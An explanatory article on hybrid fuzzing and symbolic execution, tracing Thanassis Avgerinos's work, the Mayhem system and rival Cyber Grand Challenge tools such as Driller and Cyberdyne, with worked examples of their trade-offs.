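# Thanassis Avgerinos on combining fuzzing and symbolic execution to find software bugs

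## What are fuzzing and symbolic execution, and who is Thanassis Avgerinos?

Fuzzing and symbolic execution are two automatic ways of finding bugs in software. Fuzzing runs a program on very many automatically generated inputs and watches for crashes. Symbolic execution treats the input as a set of unknowns and solves for the values that would send the program down a chosen path. The two techniques get stuck in different places, so each can help the other continue. A team from the company ForAllSecure combined them in Mayhem, which won the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest between machines that ended in 2016 and was run by DARPA, the US military's research agency.

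Thanassis Avgerinos, a co-author of Mayhem, worked on symbolic execution before combining it with fuzzing. He studied at the National Technical University of Athens and then earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University under David Brumley. Avgerinos (2014), in *Exploiting Trade-offs in Symbolic Execution for Identifying Security Bugs*, examined what a symbolic execution system gains and loses when it discards some of the program states it is tracking, or merges several of them into one longer formula. The merging technique, called veritesting, used symbolic execution without fuzzing and found more than 11,687 bugs in over 33,248 programs from the Debian version of Linux. Debian's latest release already contained 202 of the resulting fixes.

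The name Mayhem refers to two systems. *Unleashing MAYHEM on Binary Code* (Cha, Avgerinos and colleagues, 2012) first used it for a research tool that searched binaries (compiled programs, without their source code) for exploitable bugs and attached a working exploit to every report. The 2016 contest system was much larger, since it also had to repair programs and decide when to attack. Avgerinos, Brumley and colleagues describe it in *The Mayhem Cyber Reasoning System* (2018), on which Avgerinos is the first of seven authors.

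He founded ForAllSecure with Brumley and Alex Rebert, a fellow student. On an older home page, Avgerinos says he began working there in July 2014, while Bugcrowd (2025), the security firm that bought the company in November 2025, says it was founded in 2012. He is now an assistant professor at the University of Athens. He is rarely quoted directly about the technology. In *The Story of Mayhem*, a post on the company's blog by Mastilak (2021), he explains the name Mayhem: "We wanted a name for a system that 'breaks' programs." Most public explanations of why the two techniques belong together come from joint papers and from his colleagues.

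### Guessing, with and without feedback

The simplest fuzzers choose inputs at random and keep nothing from one run to the next. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps the inputs that reached new code and builds on them. American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), an open-source fuzzer, does this in a loop described in its documentation. The user supplies some starting inputs, or seeds, which AFL puts in a queue. AFL takes the next input from the queue, trims it to the smallest version that leaves the program's behaviour unchanged, and mutates it repeatedly, for instance by flipping bits. It runs the program on each mutant while probes record every jump from one block of code to another. If a mutant causes a jump not seen before, AFL adds it to the queue to be mutated later. AFL saves inputs that cause crashes separately, discards the rest, and moves on to the next input in the queue.

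None of this requires analyzing what the code means. The program runs at or near its normal speed, so the fuzzer can try an enormous number of inputs, even if most of them reveal no bugs.

Tyler Nighswander, who worked on Mayhem, has used a very small program to show where this stops working. It reads two numbers and prints a message only if the first is 42 and the second is 31337. In outline:

```
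read a, b
if a == 42:
    if b == 31337:
        print the message
```

Suppose both numbers are 32-bit integers and the fuzzer draws them uniformly at random. Each has 2^32 possible values, about 4.3 billion, so a guess at either one succeeds once in 2^32 tries on average. A fuzzer without feedback must guess both correctly in the same run, which happens once in 2^64 tries. At ten thousand runs a second, the expected wait is around 58 million years.

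With coverage feedback, the fuzzer keeps the input that happens to contain 42, because that input enters the outer branch, which is new code. It can then hold the first number fixed and vary the second. Each number takes about 2^32 tries to find, and the total is now the sum of the two, roughly 8.6 billion, instead of their product. At the same speed, that takes ten days, or somewhat longer in practice because some mutations will change the 42.

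Ten days for two comparisons is still very slow, and feedback cannot speed up either one, because the program takes the same branch for every wrong guess, whether it is 41 or four billion. Stephens, Grosen and colleagues (2016) illustrate this in *Driller*, a paper on a rival tool from the University of California, Santa Barbara, with a program that fails only on the number 0x0123ABCD. Every other number follows the same path, so a coverage-guided fuzzer has the same 1 in 2^32 chance per guess as blind guessing. In a class experiment at POSTECH (2025), a South Korean university, a fuzzer without feedback ran a program of this kind more than three million times and, unsurprisingly, never reached the bug, since three million is less than a tenth of one per cent of the possible values.

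The uniform odds make Nighswander's numbers look harder to guess than they are. In binary form, 42 occupies one byte and 31337 two, and the remaining bytes are zero. A fuzzer that starts from a seed full of zeros needs to get only one byte right for 42 and two for 31337. The seed gives no such help with 0x0123ABCD, because all four of its bytes are non-zero.

### Solving for the input

Symbolic execution reaches the message in Nighswander's program almost immediately. The engine treats both numbers as unknowns, α and β. At the first comparison it splits into two states, one in which α = 42 and one in which α ≠ 42. It follows the first state to the second comparison and splits again. The state that reaches the message has the condition α = 42 and β = 31337. The engine passes this condition to a constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical conditions or shows that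 none exist, and the solver returns the two numbers. In *Inside DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge*, Ned Williamson, another member of the Mayhem team, told the podcast host Vamosi that fuzzing is like quickly guessing the answer to an equation at random, while symbolic execution is like solving it.

Here the solver only has to read the answer off the page. Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques*, give an example in which it has to do some algebra. A function takes two integers, a and b, and starts with x = 1 and y = 0. If a is not zero, it sets y to 3 + x, which is 4; if in addition b is zero, it sets x to 2(a + b). The function fails if x and y end up equal. There are three paths. With a = 0 the difference x − y is 1, and with both numbers non-zero it is −3, so neither path can fail. On the third path the difference is 2(a + b) − 4, and the solver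 looks for values with

2(a + b) − 4 = 0, a ≠ 0, b = 0.

It returns a = 2 and b = 0. The number 2 does not appear anywhere in the program as a value for a. Besides finding this failing input, the engine has shown that the other two paths are safe for every input that takes them.

Many practical tools use a variant called concolic execution (from "concrete" and "symbolic"), in which the engine follows the path of one actual input, collects the conditions along it, and then negates one of them to get an input that takes a different path. If the engine starts from a = 1 and b = 1, it meets the condition b ≠ 0, negates it, and may get back a = 1 and b = 0. That input takes the third path but does not cause the failure, because x is then 2 and y is 4. An input can therefore reach the faulty code without triggering the fault. From there, a fuzzer that keeps b = 0 and tries other small values of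 a will quickly find a = 2, which causes the failure.

Symbolic execution is slow. The engine has to interpret the program instruction by instruction, while a fuzzer just runs it, and Stephens and colleagues note that the solver is working on an NP-complete problem, for which no fast general method is known. Baldoni and colleagues add that non-linear arithmetic is a major obstacle for solvers, and that calls into outside code can have side effects the engine does not account for. The extra time is usually worth spending on exact comparisons, but not when the number of paths grows too large.

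### When the paths multiply

Every branch that depends on the input can double the number of paths. This is called path explosion, and loops are the usual cause. Stephens and colleagues give the example of a program that reads 100 characters, counts how many are the letter B, and fails if the count is exactly 25. The engine splits every state each time the program checks a character, which produces 2^100 states, a number with 31 digits.

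Many inputs trigger the bug. About 2.4 × 10^23 of those paths contain exactly 25 Bs, and only the total number of Bs matters to the program. But the engine treats each arrangement of Bs as a separate case. Even if it picked paths at random instead of trying to cover them all, only about one in five million would contain exactly 25 Bs.

A coverage-guided fuzzer records how often the "yes, a B" branch ran and keeps inputs that bring that count to a new value, wherever the Bs appear in the text. It doesn't need to track each arrangement of letters. It can build an input with two Bs from one with one B, an input with four from one with two, and so on. The paper's account slightly simplifies AFL, which, as the same authors explain, groups loop counts into bands that start at 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. If those bands apply to this counter, the fuzzer treats an input with 17 Bs as no more progress than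 one with 16, and it has to get from 16 to 25 with mutations that change several characters at once. That is still far less work than exploring 2^100 states.

Avgerinos's veritesting addresses this weakness by merging paths. At each character, the engine can add "1 if this is a B, otherwise 0" to a running total and continue with one state and a longer formula. This reduces the number of states but makes the formula harder to solve, a trade-off the dissertation names. Two years later, Stephens and colleagues judged that veritesting delays the explosion but does not prevent it.

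They explain the division of labour by distinguishing two kinds of input. General input, such as a user's name, has a wide range of useful values, and fuzzers explore it well. Specific input, such as a hash of that name, must have one of very few values, so a solver is better at finding it. Real programs use both. For example, a server may compare the first word of a message with a short list of commands, then pass the rest to the code for that command. A solver can find the command word, which random mutation would almost never produce. The fuzzer can then vary the parameters, which would give a symbolic engine too many paths to explore. *A Tight Integration of Symbolic Execution and Fuzzing*, by Vinçont, Bardin and Marcozzi, who were on neither team, describes the same weaknesses. Fuzzing struggles with complex conditions, while symbolic execution is limited by path explosion and the computation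 needed to solve constraints.

In hybrid fuzzing, a fuzzer and a symbolic or concolic executor work on the same program and exchange inputs, as in Mayhem and Driller. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme, Cadar and Roychoudhury count symbolic execution as a form of fuzzing, but the Mayhem team treats them as separate techniques.

### The rules of the Cyber Grand Challenge

Much of what outsiders know about Mayhem comes from this contest, whose rules shaped the system. DARPA asked for cyber reasoning systems, which find and repair software vulnerabilities without human help. The systems were given only binaries. *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018) reports that more than 100 US entrants registered and seven reached the final, where an air gap isolated the machines from their makers.

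The programs ran on DECREE, an operating system that DARPA had built for the contest, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge* archive. DECREE had only seven system calls, which are requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to receive data. An ordinary system has hundreds. As Williamson understood it, DARPA wanted to compare search methods and spare the teams the tedious work of supporting all of Linux. The choice probably also favoured symbolic execution, which has to model the effect of every system call, so the contest's results may overstate how well symbolic execution works on everyday software.

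In the qualifying event of 2015 each system had 24 hours to deal with 131 unfamiliar binaries. Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, who designed the scoring, explain that a system had to return a repaired version of each program and could also submit an input that exposed the flaw. A plain crash sufficed as proof. The score for each program was a product:

availability × security × evaluation.

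Availability ranged from 0 to 1 and fell if the repaired program lost functions, ran slowly or used too much memory. Security ranged from 0 to 2 and was 0 unless the repair stopped at least one of the organisers' attacks. Evaluation was 2 with a working crash and 1 without one. A perfect repair therefore earned 4 points with a crash and 2 without one. A crash with no repair earned nothing, so finding bugs was not enough to qualify.

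The final took place in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016, and its attack requirements were stricter. A system now had to either crash a rival's program with agreed values in two of the processor's registers, which represented taking control of the machine, or read four consecutive bytes from a protected page of memory, which represented stealing a secret. It attacked the versions its six rivals were running, and they could study its repairs. Price and colleagues kept the three-part product and summed it over all programs and 96 rounds. The security term was 2 in any round in which no rival broke in, and 1 otherwise. The evaluation term rose from 1 to 2 with the share of rivals successfully attacked. Slowing a program by more than five per cent lowered the score, and installing a repair took the program out of service for a round, in which it scored zero. Rebert told Vamosi that a system did best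 to leave a bug unrepaired if it predicted no attack on the program.

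## How did Mayhem divide the work and the computing time?

Cha and colleagues built the first version of Mayhem in 2012 as a symbolic executor with no fuzzer. Memory was the resource they had to ration.

A symbolic executor can explore a program in two ways. An online executor forks at every branch and keeps all the unfinished states in memory. It never repeats an instruction, but the memory fills up as branches accumulate. An offline, or concolic, executor handles one path at a time. It needs little memory, but for each new path it has to rerun the program from the start to the branch where that path begins, which may be millions of instructions in.

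Mayhem switched between the two, a method Cha and colleagues called hybrid symbolic execution. It started online. When memory use or the number of live states reached a cap, it stopped forking and began writing states to disk as checkpoints. A checkpoint held the conditions collected along the path and averaged about 30 kilobytes, because Mayhem discarded the program's actual memory. Once the remaining states had finished, Mayhem picked a checkpoint, found an input that satisfied its conditions, and ran the program normally on that input until it reached the instruction where the saved state had stopped. Then it resumed forking. This reran the program's instructions without repeating the slow symbolic work.

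Covering every path through echo, a small utility that prints its arguments, with six unknown bytes took 1,400 seconds in offline mode and about 25 in online mode. The team also ran a Windows program for an hour in each mode, and hybrid execution was ten times as fast as offline execution.

Both halves of Mayhem's hybrid method are symbolic execution, and neither tries random inputs, so it is not hybrid fuzzing despite the name. Cha and colleagues called it "completely different" from earlier work that interleaved random testing with concolic execution. The 2012 system tracked which instructions handled data from the input and ran the rest directly on the processor, which made the analysis about eight times faster. In a sample of 24 programs, more than 95 per cent of instructions did not handle such data.

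The team tested Mayhem on 29 programs with exploitable bugs, 22 for Linux and seven for Windows, and it produced a working exploit for every one. Two of the bugs were new. The exploits took between 1.9 seconds and almost four hours each. For ten of the programs, however, the team gave Mayhem an input already known to crash the program. In a follow-up test on six programs, they supplied less and less of the crashing input, and in most cases they reached a point where removing a single character could stop Mayhem from finding the bug in time. On such programs the symbolic executor needed something else to bring it close to the bug, which a fuzzer can do.

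### Debian, at 28 cents a bug

Before adding a fuzzer, the group made the symbolic executor better at handling many paths. Avgerinos, Rebert and colleagues (2014) describe the method, which merges paths, in *Enhancing Symbolic Execution with Veritesting*. The engine follows single paths until it reaches a branch that depends on the input. It then looks ahead, and if the next stretch of code contains no system calls or similar obstacles, it combines all the routes through that stretch into one formula before returning to single paths. They tested it on a B-counting program like the one in *Driller*, but with a target of 75. Veritesting found the bug in 47 seconds, while four symbolic executors, including the 2012 Mayhem, ran for an hour without finding it.

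In half-hour runs on each of 1,023 ordinary Linux programs, the engine found 148 bugs with veritesting and 76 without, though the runs with veritesting missed 13 of those 76. Veritesting raised the solver's share of the running time from 19 to 63 per cent. It helped on average, improving coverage on 446 programs, but it reduced coverage on 206.

The group then ran the symbolic executor on all of Debian. In the later and larger of two counts, Brumley reports 2.6 million crashes and 13,875 new bugs from 37,391 programs, with 250 exploits that would give an attacker a command line on the machine. He puts the cost at 28 cents per new bug and $21 per exploit.

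Both prices seem to come from the earlier count. In the veritesting paper, 28 cents is an estimate of what Amazon would have charged per unique crash, since the team used its own cluster of 100 virtual machines. At that price, the 11,687 bugs of the earlier count cost about $3,270, or $21.50 for each of its 152 confirmed exploits. Brumley's figures for computing time are inconsistent. He gives five minutes per program and three years in total, but that total works out to about 42 minutes for each of the 37,391 programs. Reid adds in *Enhancing symbolic execution with veritesting*, a set of notes on the paper, that prices change and that sorting crashes into distinct bugs is inexact. The team sorted them by the chain of function calls active at the crash, so one fault reached by two routes can count twice.

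The bugs were still cheap to find, but it is less clear whether they mattered. When the first 1,200 reports went out, Rebert (2013) told a security mailing list that most of the bugs had no security implications. Mayhem had not tested input from the network, which is how most remote attacks arrive. The search was also shallow. In the earlier count, the team used the same few short arguments and small files for every program, and in more than a quarter of the 33,248 programs the engine never reached a branch that depended on the input.

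### When the team changed its mind

Brumley says the group had regarded symbolic execution as the academically promising technique, but learned during the Cyber Grand Challenge that looking for the single best technique was a mistake. He now argues that a portfolio of cooperating techniques will always outperform any one of them. Mastilak dates the group's work on combining the techniques much earlier, writing in the company's 2021 post that by 2011 the founders had already done years of research on "fuzzing combined with symbolic execution".

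The 2012 paper supports Brumley's account. It describes a system with no fuzzer, and Avgerinos and Rebert co-wrote it at the time. Mastilak wrote about the company's history ten years later, when ForAllSecure was selling Mayhem as a fuzzing product.

Still, the group did not discover fuzzing at the contest. In 2014 Rebert, Avgerinos and others published *Optimizing Seed Selection for Fuzzing*, on how to choose starting inputs when there are far too many. Musca (2016), in *The Cyber Grand Challenge*, a student paper from Tufts University, summarises the method that did best, which looks for the smallest set of seeds that together reach all the code the full collection reaches. Suppose four PDF files reach these blocks of a PDF reader:

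- file A: blocks 1, 2 and 3
- file B: blocks 3 and 4
- file C: blocks 4 and 5
- file D: blocks 2 and 5

Files A and C cover all five blocks, so the fuzzer can start from those two and skip B and D. A year later, Cha, Woo and Brumley (2015), in *Program-Adaptive Mutational Fuzzing*, used symbolic analysis of a single run to decide how much of the input a fuzzer should change at a time. On eight programs, they found an average of 38.6 per cent more bugs than three earlier fuzzers did in the same time. Symbolic analysis already helped the fuzzer here, but only by tuning it, and the two did not exchange inputs.

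Brumley admits, in an undated post for ForAllSecure, that the group wrote "far less" about fuzzing than about symbolic execution in its academic work. That may explain why the change looks more sudden to outsiders than it was. DARPA announced the contest in October 2013, and LegitBS's *What is Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016) dates the qualifying event to 3 June 2015. Musca's summary of *Unleashing the Mayhem CRS*, the company's 2016 post about the system it had entered, lists both symbolic execution and directed fuzzing. The team therefore combined the two between the 2012 paper and the summer of 2015, most likely while preparing for the qualifier.

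### One program, two engines

According to the team, the two engines in the contest system worked on the same program and shared results through a central database. When either engine found an input that did something interesting, such as reaching new code, it saved the input there for the other to use.

Take a program that rejects any message whose first four bytes differ from a fixed value and otherwise reads a list of records. The exchange would go roughly like this:

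1. The fuzzer tries many messages. It covers the code that handles rejected ones and then stalls at the four-byte check.
2. The symbolic executor takes one of the saved messages from the database, follows its path to the check, and solves for the four bytes that pass.
3. It saves the new message. The fuzzer picks it up, finds that it reaches new code, and starts mutating the records.
4. If the fuzzer stalls again at a later check, the symbolic executor can start from a message that has already passed the first one.

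Brumley, too, says that the symbolic executor often reached a promising part of the program and the fuzzer then found the bug there. This is one reason to be careful with his figure that fuzzing found 67 per cent of the bugs.

The two engines filled the database at very different rates. In ForAllSecure's *Applying Cyber Grand Challenge Technology To Real Software*, Williamson notes that a fuzzer produces inputs very quickly but many are duplicates or meaningless, whereas every input from the symbolic executor is guaranteed to take a distinct path. A solver that produces one new input every few seconds can therefore still be worth the processor time if that input reaches code the fuzzer could not.

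Sharing inputs connects the two engines loosely, so either can keep working if the other is busy or stuck, and neither depends on how the other works. But the fuzzer receives a message that passes the check with no record of which four bytes made it pass, so some of its mutants will break them. If the message is 100 bytes long and the fuzzer changes one byte at random, only four per cent of the mutants touch those bytes. If it changes 20 at once, about 60 per cent do, and the program rejects nearly all of those at the first check. After the contest, Williamson tried the combination on an ordinary Linux program and said the test showed only the "superficial effect of merging corpora", a corpus being a collection of saved inputs. He expected the two approaches to converge further.

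Mayhem also went back to the crashes it had found. Brumley reasons that a crash means the program's data no longer matches what its code assumes, and that another bug is probably nearby. The final added another reason to revisit crashes, because a crash alone no longer counted as an attack.

Cha and colleagues describe a function that copies its input into a 100-byte buffer without checking the length. A long input overwrites a pointer and also the return address, where the processor continues when the function ends, so anyone who controls that address controls the program. Before the function ends, though, the program follows the damaged pointer to a second pointer and then follows that one. A long random input crashes at the first pointer, before the program uses the return address, so the crash doesn't show that an attacker could take control. The 2012 version of Mayhem produced three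 inputs for this function. One crashed at the first pointer and one at the second. In the third, both pointers led to valid memory, so the function reached its end and jumped to an address the attacker chose. A fuzzer would find the first crash easily, but the third input needs exact addresses in the right places, which the solver can work out.

The repair side of Mayhem also helped the fuzzer. A compiler can add the fuzzer's coverage probes when the source code is available, but the contest supplied only binaries. Mayhem already had tools for rewriting binaries to install repairs, so the team used them to add the probes too. This is faster than the usual alternative of running the program inside an emulator.

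### Which program gets the machines

For the earlier Debian count, the group had used a simple queue. Each free machine took the next program and analyzed it for at most 15 minutes. This suits a survey, where every program matters equally.

Brumley says the team did not know before the contest whether DARPA would send ten programs or a thousand, so Mayhem had to reassign its machines during it. Mayhem gave more machines to programs in which it kept finding new bugs.

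The rule makes sense if bugs cluster, which is also the idea behind exploring crashes. It fits the contest's scoring less well, because in the final, one exploit that worked against all six rivals already earned the full attack score for that program. A second bug helped the attack only against rivals who had repaired the first, although knowing about it also helped Mayhem repair its own copy. A first exploit in a program Mayhem had not yet exploited could as much as double that program's score. A good schedule would have to weigh these benefits against each other, and Brumley does not say how Mayhem did this or how many machines it moved.

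### When to call the solver

For each program, Mayhem had to divide computing time between its fuzzer and its symbolic executor. Brumley's post for ForAllSecure says the general policy is to fuzz continuously in the background and use symbolic execution on some of the runs. He says fuzzing runs hundreds of tests per second, while symbolic execution takes seconds or longer per test. Neither he nor Williamson says how many processors each engine had or how the runs were chosen. Williamson does say that the engineers spent thousands of hours over two years on preparation, concentrating on the symbolic executor.

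A simple calculation gives an idea of when solving is worth the time. It is an illustration and not Mayhem's own rule. Suppose the fuzzer makes r runs per second and each run has a chance p of passing a certain check. On average it passes after 1/(rp) seconds, so the solver is the better choice if it needs less time than that. With r = 1,000, and a check that requires certain bytes to match exactly, the waits are:

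| Bytes that must match | p | Average wait for the fuzzer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2^-8 | 0.26 seconds |
| 2 | 2^-16 | 66 seconds |
| 3 | 2^-24 | 4.7 hours |
| 4 | 2^-32 | 50 days |

The fuzzer's wait grows by a factor of 256 with each byte it has to guess, so the exact speed of the solver hardly matters. In the veritesting tests, ordinary symbolic execution took less than a second on 56 per cent of paths. At that speed, the solver is slower than the fuzzer for one byte but much faster for two.

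A real system does not know p, but it can estimate it from the fuzzer's failures. If the fuzzer has been trying to pass a check for T seconds, it has made rT attempts, and the chance that all of them failed is about e^(-prT). That chance is below five per cent when p is greater than 3/(rT). So after T seconds of failure, p is probably smaller than 3/(rT), and the average wait 1/(rp) is probably longer than T/3, whatever the fuzzer's speed. After a minute without progress, a solver that needs less than 20 seconds is likely to be the better choice. Stephens and colleagues designed Driller to use a similar signal, starting its concolic engine when the fuzzer stops making progress.

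The solver can also fail. If each attempt takes t seconds and independently succeeds with probability q, a success takes t/q seconds on average. If ten-second attempts work one time in five, a success takes 50 seconds on average, which is still slightly less than guessing two bytes would take. With veritesting, 6.4 per cent of the analyses ran out of time, compared with 1.2 per cent without it. Neither engine can get past some checks, such as a comparison with a cryptographic hash, so a scheduler that called the solver whenever the fuzzer stalled would waste a lot of time on them.

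## How does Mayhem's design differ from Driller and similar tools?

Driller follows a fixed rule and calls the solver only when the fuzzer stops finding new code. Stephens and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Barbara, built it by combining the existing fuzzer AFL, whose logic they left unchanged, with angr, an open-source symbolic execution engine from their own laboratory. They published the code and their test settings, which is why much more is known about how Driller alternated between its engines than about how Mayhem did.

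### Compartments and the checks between them

Stephens and colleagues picture a program as a set of compartments. A fuzzer gets around easily inside each one, but the checks between them accept only a few specific values. Driller uses the solver for those checks and leaves the rest of the exploring to AFL:

1. AFL fuzzes the program, with or without seeds. Driller counts it as stuck when a set number of mutations, proportional to the length of the input, has produced no new jump between blocks of code.
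2. Driller gives angr the inputs that AFL found interesting. These were the first to cause some jump, or the first to bring a loop's count into a new band.
3. angr follows the path of each input. At every branch it checks whether the other direction would be a jump that AFL has never seen. If so, it solves for an input that goes that way, then continues along the original path.
4. The new inputs go into AFL's queue, and AFL starts mutating them.

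Driller solves only for jumps that AFL has missed. Earlier tools that combined fuzzing with concolic execution negated one condition after another, even where a fuzzer could have reached the same code with less computation.

To stay on one path, angr first fixes every byte of the input to the value AFL used. Only one direction is then possible at each branch, so the number of states never grows. When angr finds a jump worth solving for, it removes the fixed values but keeps the conditions collected along the path. Stephens and colleagues illustrate this by adding a second check to their B-counting program, a four-byte number that must equal 0x42d614f8. AFL can gradually build an input with 25 Bs but cannot guess the number. Then angr traces that input as far as the second check, removes the fixed values, and solves for an input with 25 Bs and the right number, without exploring other arrangements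 of Bs.

Some checks have several parts, and AFL would immediately get stuck again if an input passed only the first. After each new jump, angr therefore explores a set number of further blocks before passing its results to AFL.

Driller went through the cycle three times on one of the contest's programs. The program models electrical circuits and first reads a number that selects a mode, either 13,980 to build a model or 809,110 to examine one. AFL found 58 blocks of code and got stuck. angr supplied both numbers, but AFL soon stopped at another check, and angr got it past that one too. AFL then found 271 more blocks, mostly code for parsing the circuit design. The third call to angr reached 74 blocks that add particular components, such as 15-amp and 20-amp circuit breakers, and from there AFL found the crash. The search took about two and a quarter hours.

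Like 42 in Nighswander's program, 15 and 20 are easy to reach from a seed full of zeros. AFL probably got stuck because the number also had to be in the right place in a correctly formatted description of the component.

Getting past a check once does not always let the fuzzer continue. In their slides, Stephens and colleagues show a program that reads some data and then a hash of that data, and continues only if the two match. Even if AFL starts with a matching pair, almost any change it makes to the data changes the required hash, so the program rejects nearly every mutant.

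### Driller and Mayhem side by side

In ForAllSecure's post on testing real software, Williamson calls the symbolic executor Mayhem's core. The Santa Barbara team instead built Driller around the fuzzer AFL and added angr, a symbolic executor, for the checks AFL could not pass.

angr itself owes something to Avgerinos's earlier work. The Driller slides describe it as "influenced by Mayhem", and the paper makes clear that this means the 2012 research tool, which he co-wrote. One idea that the paper credits Mayhem with popularising concerns memory. When a program reads from an address that depends on the input, angr can leave the address unknown and consider several possibilities. When the program writes to such an address, angr picks one possible value and keeps to it. Leaving both open could make the conditions grow quadratically as the program read and wrote through the same unknown address.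 The price is that angr misses inputs that would have written somewhere else.

Driller and Mayhem also differ in when they start symbolic execution. Driller calls angr only when AFL is stuck, whereas Brumley describes Mayhem as fuzzing all the time and using symbolic execution on some of the runs. Waiting saves a lot of work on easy programs. Of the 126 programs in Driller's tests, AFL crashed 68 without help and got stuck on only 41. On the other 17, it kept finding new inputs for the full 24 hours without a crash. Waiting can be a mistake on programs like these, because AFL can keep finding slightly different inputs in one compartment while a check that angr might solve in seconds keeps it out of the next. Driller will not call angr until AFL stops finding new inputs. Mayhem's policy could avoid this problem, depending on which runs it chose to analyze.

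In both systems, the fuzzer and the symbolic executor pass each other complete inputs. In Driller, angr receives only AFL's interesting inputs and solves only for jumps AFL has not triggered. The Mayhem team describes a looser exchange, in which either engine could save anything interesting to the shared database. According to Brumley, Mayhem's symbolic executor also found some of the bugs itself. In Driller, angr's main job is to reach the next compartment of the program, where AFL then looks for a crash.

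Stephens and colleagues gave AFL four processor cores for each program and angr a pool of 64 cores, which all the programs shared and which took requests in the order they arrived. A trace could use at most one hour and four gigabytes of memory. If all 126 programs ran at once, AFL had 504 cores and angr had about 11 per cent of the total. It is unclear how Mayhem split its computing power between its engines, but DARPA gave every finalist, including Mayhem, 64 servers with a total of 1,280 cores and 16 terabytes of memory, according to *Mechanical Phish* (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018).

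### Mechanical Phish and Cyberdyne

Mechanical Phish, the Santa Barbara team's contest system, used Driller to find bugs and came third in the final. Driller's first-come, first-served queue would not have been enough there, because the system also had to build exploits and repairs on the same machines. Team Shellphish (2017) explain in *Cyber Grand Shellphish* that a central scheduler started jobs in order of priority until the machines were full, and stopped less important jobs to make room for urgent ones. Mechanical Phish found exploitable crashes in more than 40 programs but produced exploits for only 15. The team blames a programming error that disabled part of the exploit builder, and scheduling faults it had not been able to identify.

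The team again paired a fast method with a slow one to turn crashes into exploits. PovFuzzer changed the crashing input one byte at a time to see which bytes controlled the processor's registers. Rex used symbolic execution to find this out, and could handle input that the program had first multiplied or otherwise transformed. Symbolic execution also caught leaks that a fuzzer that only detects crashes would miss, since a program can print part of a secret without crashing. A third tool used it to trace AFL's interesting inputs and check whether any secret bytes reached the output.

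The security company Trail of Bits built its system, Cyberdyne, from two engines it wrote itself, a fuzzer called GRR and a symbolic executor called PySymEmu. Cyberdyne entered the qualifying event and later did much of the bug-finding for Deep Red, one of the finalists. *The Past, Present, and Future of Cyberdyne* (Goodman and Dinaburg, 2018) describes a shared collection that kept as few inputs as possible while covering all the code reached so far. The seed selection method that Rebert and Avgerinos studied in 2014 uses the same principle. An input could start in PySymEmu, go through several rounds of mutation in GRR, and then crash the program.

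Cyberdyne also had a component that spliced inputs together. Goodman and Dinaburg give the example of a game that asks for a name, presents a maze, and crashes on the high-score screen if the name is too long. Triggering the crash requires both typing a long name, which is easy, and solving the maze, which is hard. Once the collection contains one input with a long name and another that solves the maze, splicing them can trigger the crash without Cyberdyne having to solve the maze again.

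As Trail of Bits' *A fuzzer and a symbolic executor walk into a cloud* explains, the engines could exchange more than inputs, because GRR could save a snapshot of a running program and PySymEmu could start from it. Driller has to trace each input symbolically from the beginning, which takes a lot of computation if the interesting check comes late in the run.

Cyberdyne divided machines between programs by the opposite rule to Mayhem's. It gave every program an equal share, then reduced a program's share once it had found a vulnerability in that program. Goodman and Dinaburg argue that this was the sensible choice when the aim was to exploit as many programs as possible, and it does fit the final's scoring better. Mayhem's rule would make more sense for a company that wants to remove as many bugs as possible from its own software.

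They also varied how precisely GRR recorded coverage. In their experiments, fuzzing could find most shallow bugs within 30 minutes, but only with a very coarse record. Many inputs then count as duplicates, so the fuzzer keeps fewer and can spend more time on each. Finding deeper bugs required a precise record, which lets the fuzzer keep inputs that make small advances toward them.

### When symbolic execution got faster

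All these systems had to use symbolic execution sparingly because it was slow. Two later tools, QSYM (2018) and SymCC (2020), made it much faster. Reid's notes on the contest's test programs, *DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge (CGC)*, list the papers on both tools.

angr translates each machine instruction into an intermediate language and then interprets the result. QSYM skips the translation and runs the program on the processor, doing symbolic work only for instructions that handle data from the input. The 2012 Mayhem had already separated instructions in this way. QSYM also accepts answers that may be wrong. If the solver cannot satisfy all the conditions along a path, QSYM asks it to satisfy only the last one and gives the result to the fuzzer anyway. A wrong answer costs the fuzzer one run, perhaps a thousandth of a second, and a right one may open a new part of the program. A symbolic executor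 working alone could not afford to be so careless, because its results are supposed to be correct.

SymCC is a compiler that adds the code for collecting conditions to the program before it runs, so nothing has to be interpreted later. Its developers found it ten times as fast as QSYM on average. But it needs the source code, so it would have been no use in a contest that supplied only binaries. It also does not speed up the solver, so a check that involves difficult arithmetic can still take a long time.

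Faster tracing leaves less reason to wait until the fuzzer is stuck. QSYM runs alongside the fuzzer and continuously works through its inputs, which is closer to Brumley's account of Mayhem than to Driller. A fuzzer can still save inputs faster than a symbolic executor can process them, so the harder decision is which input to trace next. DigFuzz, a hybrid fuzzer from 2019, estimates the chance of each branch from how often the fuzzer has taken it, multiplies these chances along a path, and sends the least likely paths to the solver first. For a branch the fuzzer has never taken in n attempts, it uses a chance of 3/n, the same as the upper bound in the earlier calculation of when to stop guessing.

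### A shared idea

Other teams besides Avgerinos's also combined fuzzing with symbolic execution. Williamson writes that ForAllSecure "and other teams" found the combination more effective than either technique by itself, and Goodman and Dinaburg say that most of the contest's entrants used both. The Santa Barbara team assembled its first version in the two and a half weeks before the qualifying event of June 2015. Mayhem also had both engines by then.

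Some research tools had combined the techniques before that. Stephens and colleagues describe one, Hybrid Fuzz Testing. It used symbolic execution to find branching points early in a program, then ran random inputs restricted to the paths that led there. The restriction keeps the fuzzer from failing checks it has already passed, which is a problem for any system that exchanges only finished inputs. But the symbolic stage ran into path explosion and could not get past checks deeper in the program.

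The teams worked separately but had read some of the same papers and used some of the same tools. Team Shellphish say that every competitor used AFL, but that claim is hard to reconcile with Trail of Bits' account of writing GRR, so it is weak evidence about which fuzzer Mayhem ran. The clearest technical difference in fuzzing is how the systems measured coverage in programs without source code. Driller ran AFL inside an emulator and GRR was an emulator, whereas Mayhem inserted its probes directly into the program.

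## Does the evidence show that the combination finds more bugs?

According to Brumley, fuzzing accounted for 67 per cent of the bugs Mayhem had found by the end of the Cyber Grand Challenge, and symbolic execution for the other 33 per cent. He credits each bug only to the engine that finally found it, so the fuzzer's share includes bugs it reached with the symbolic executor's help.

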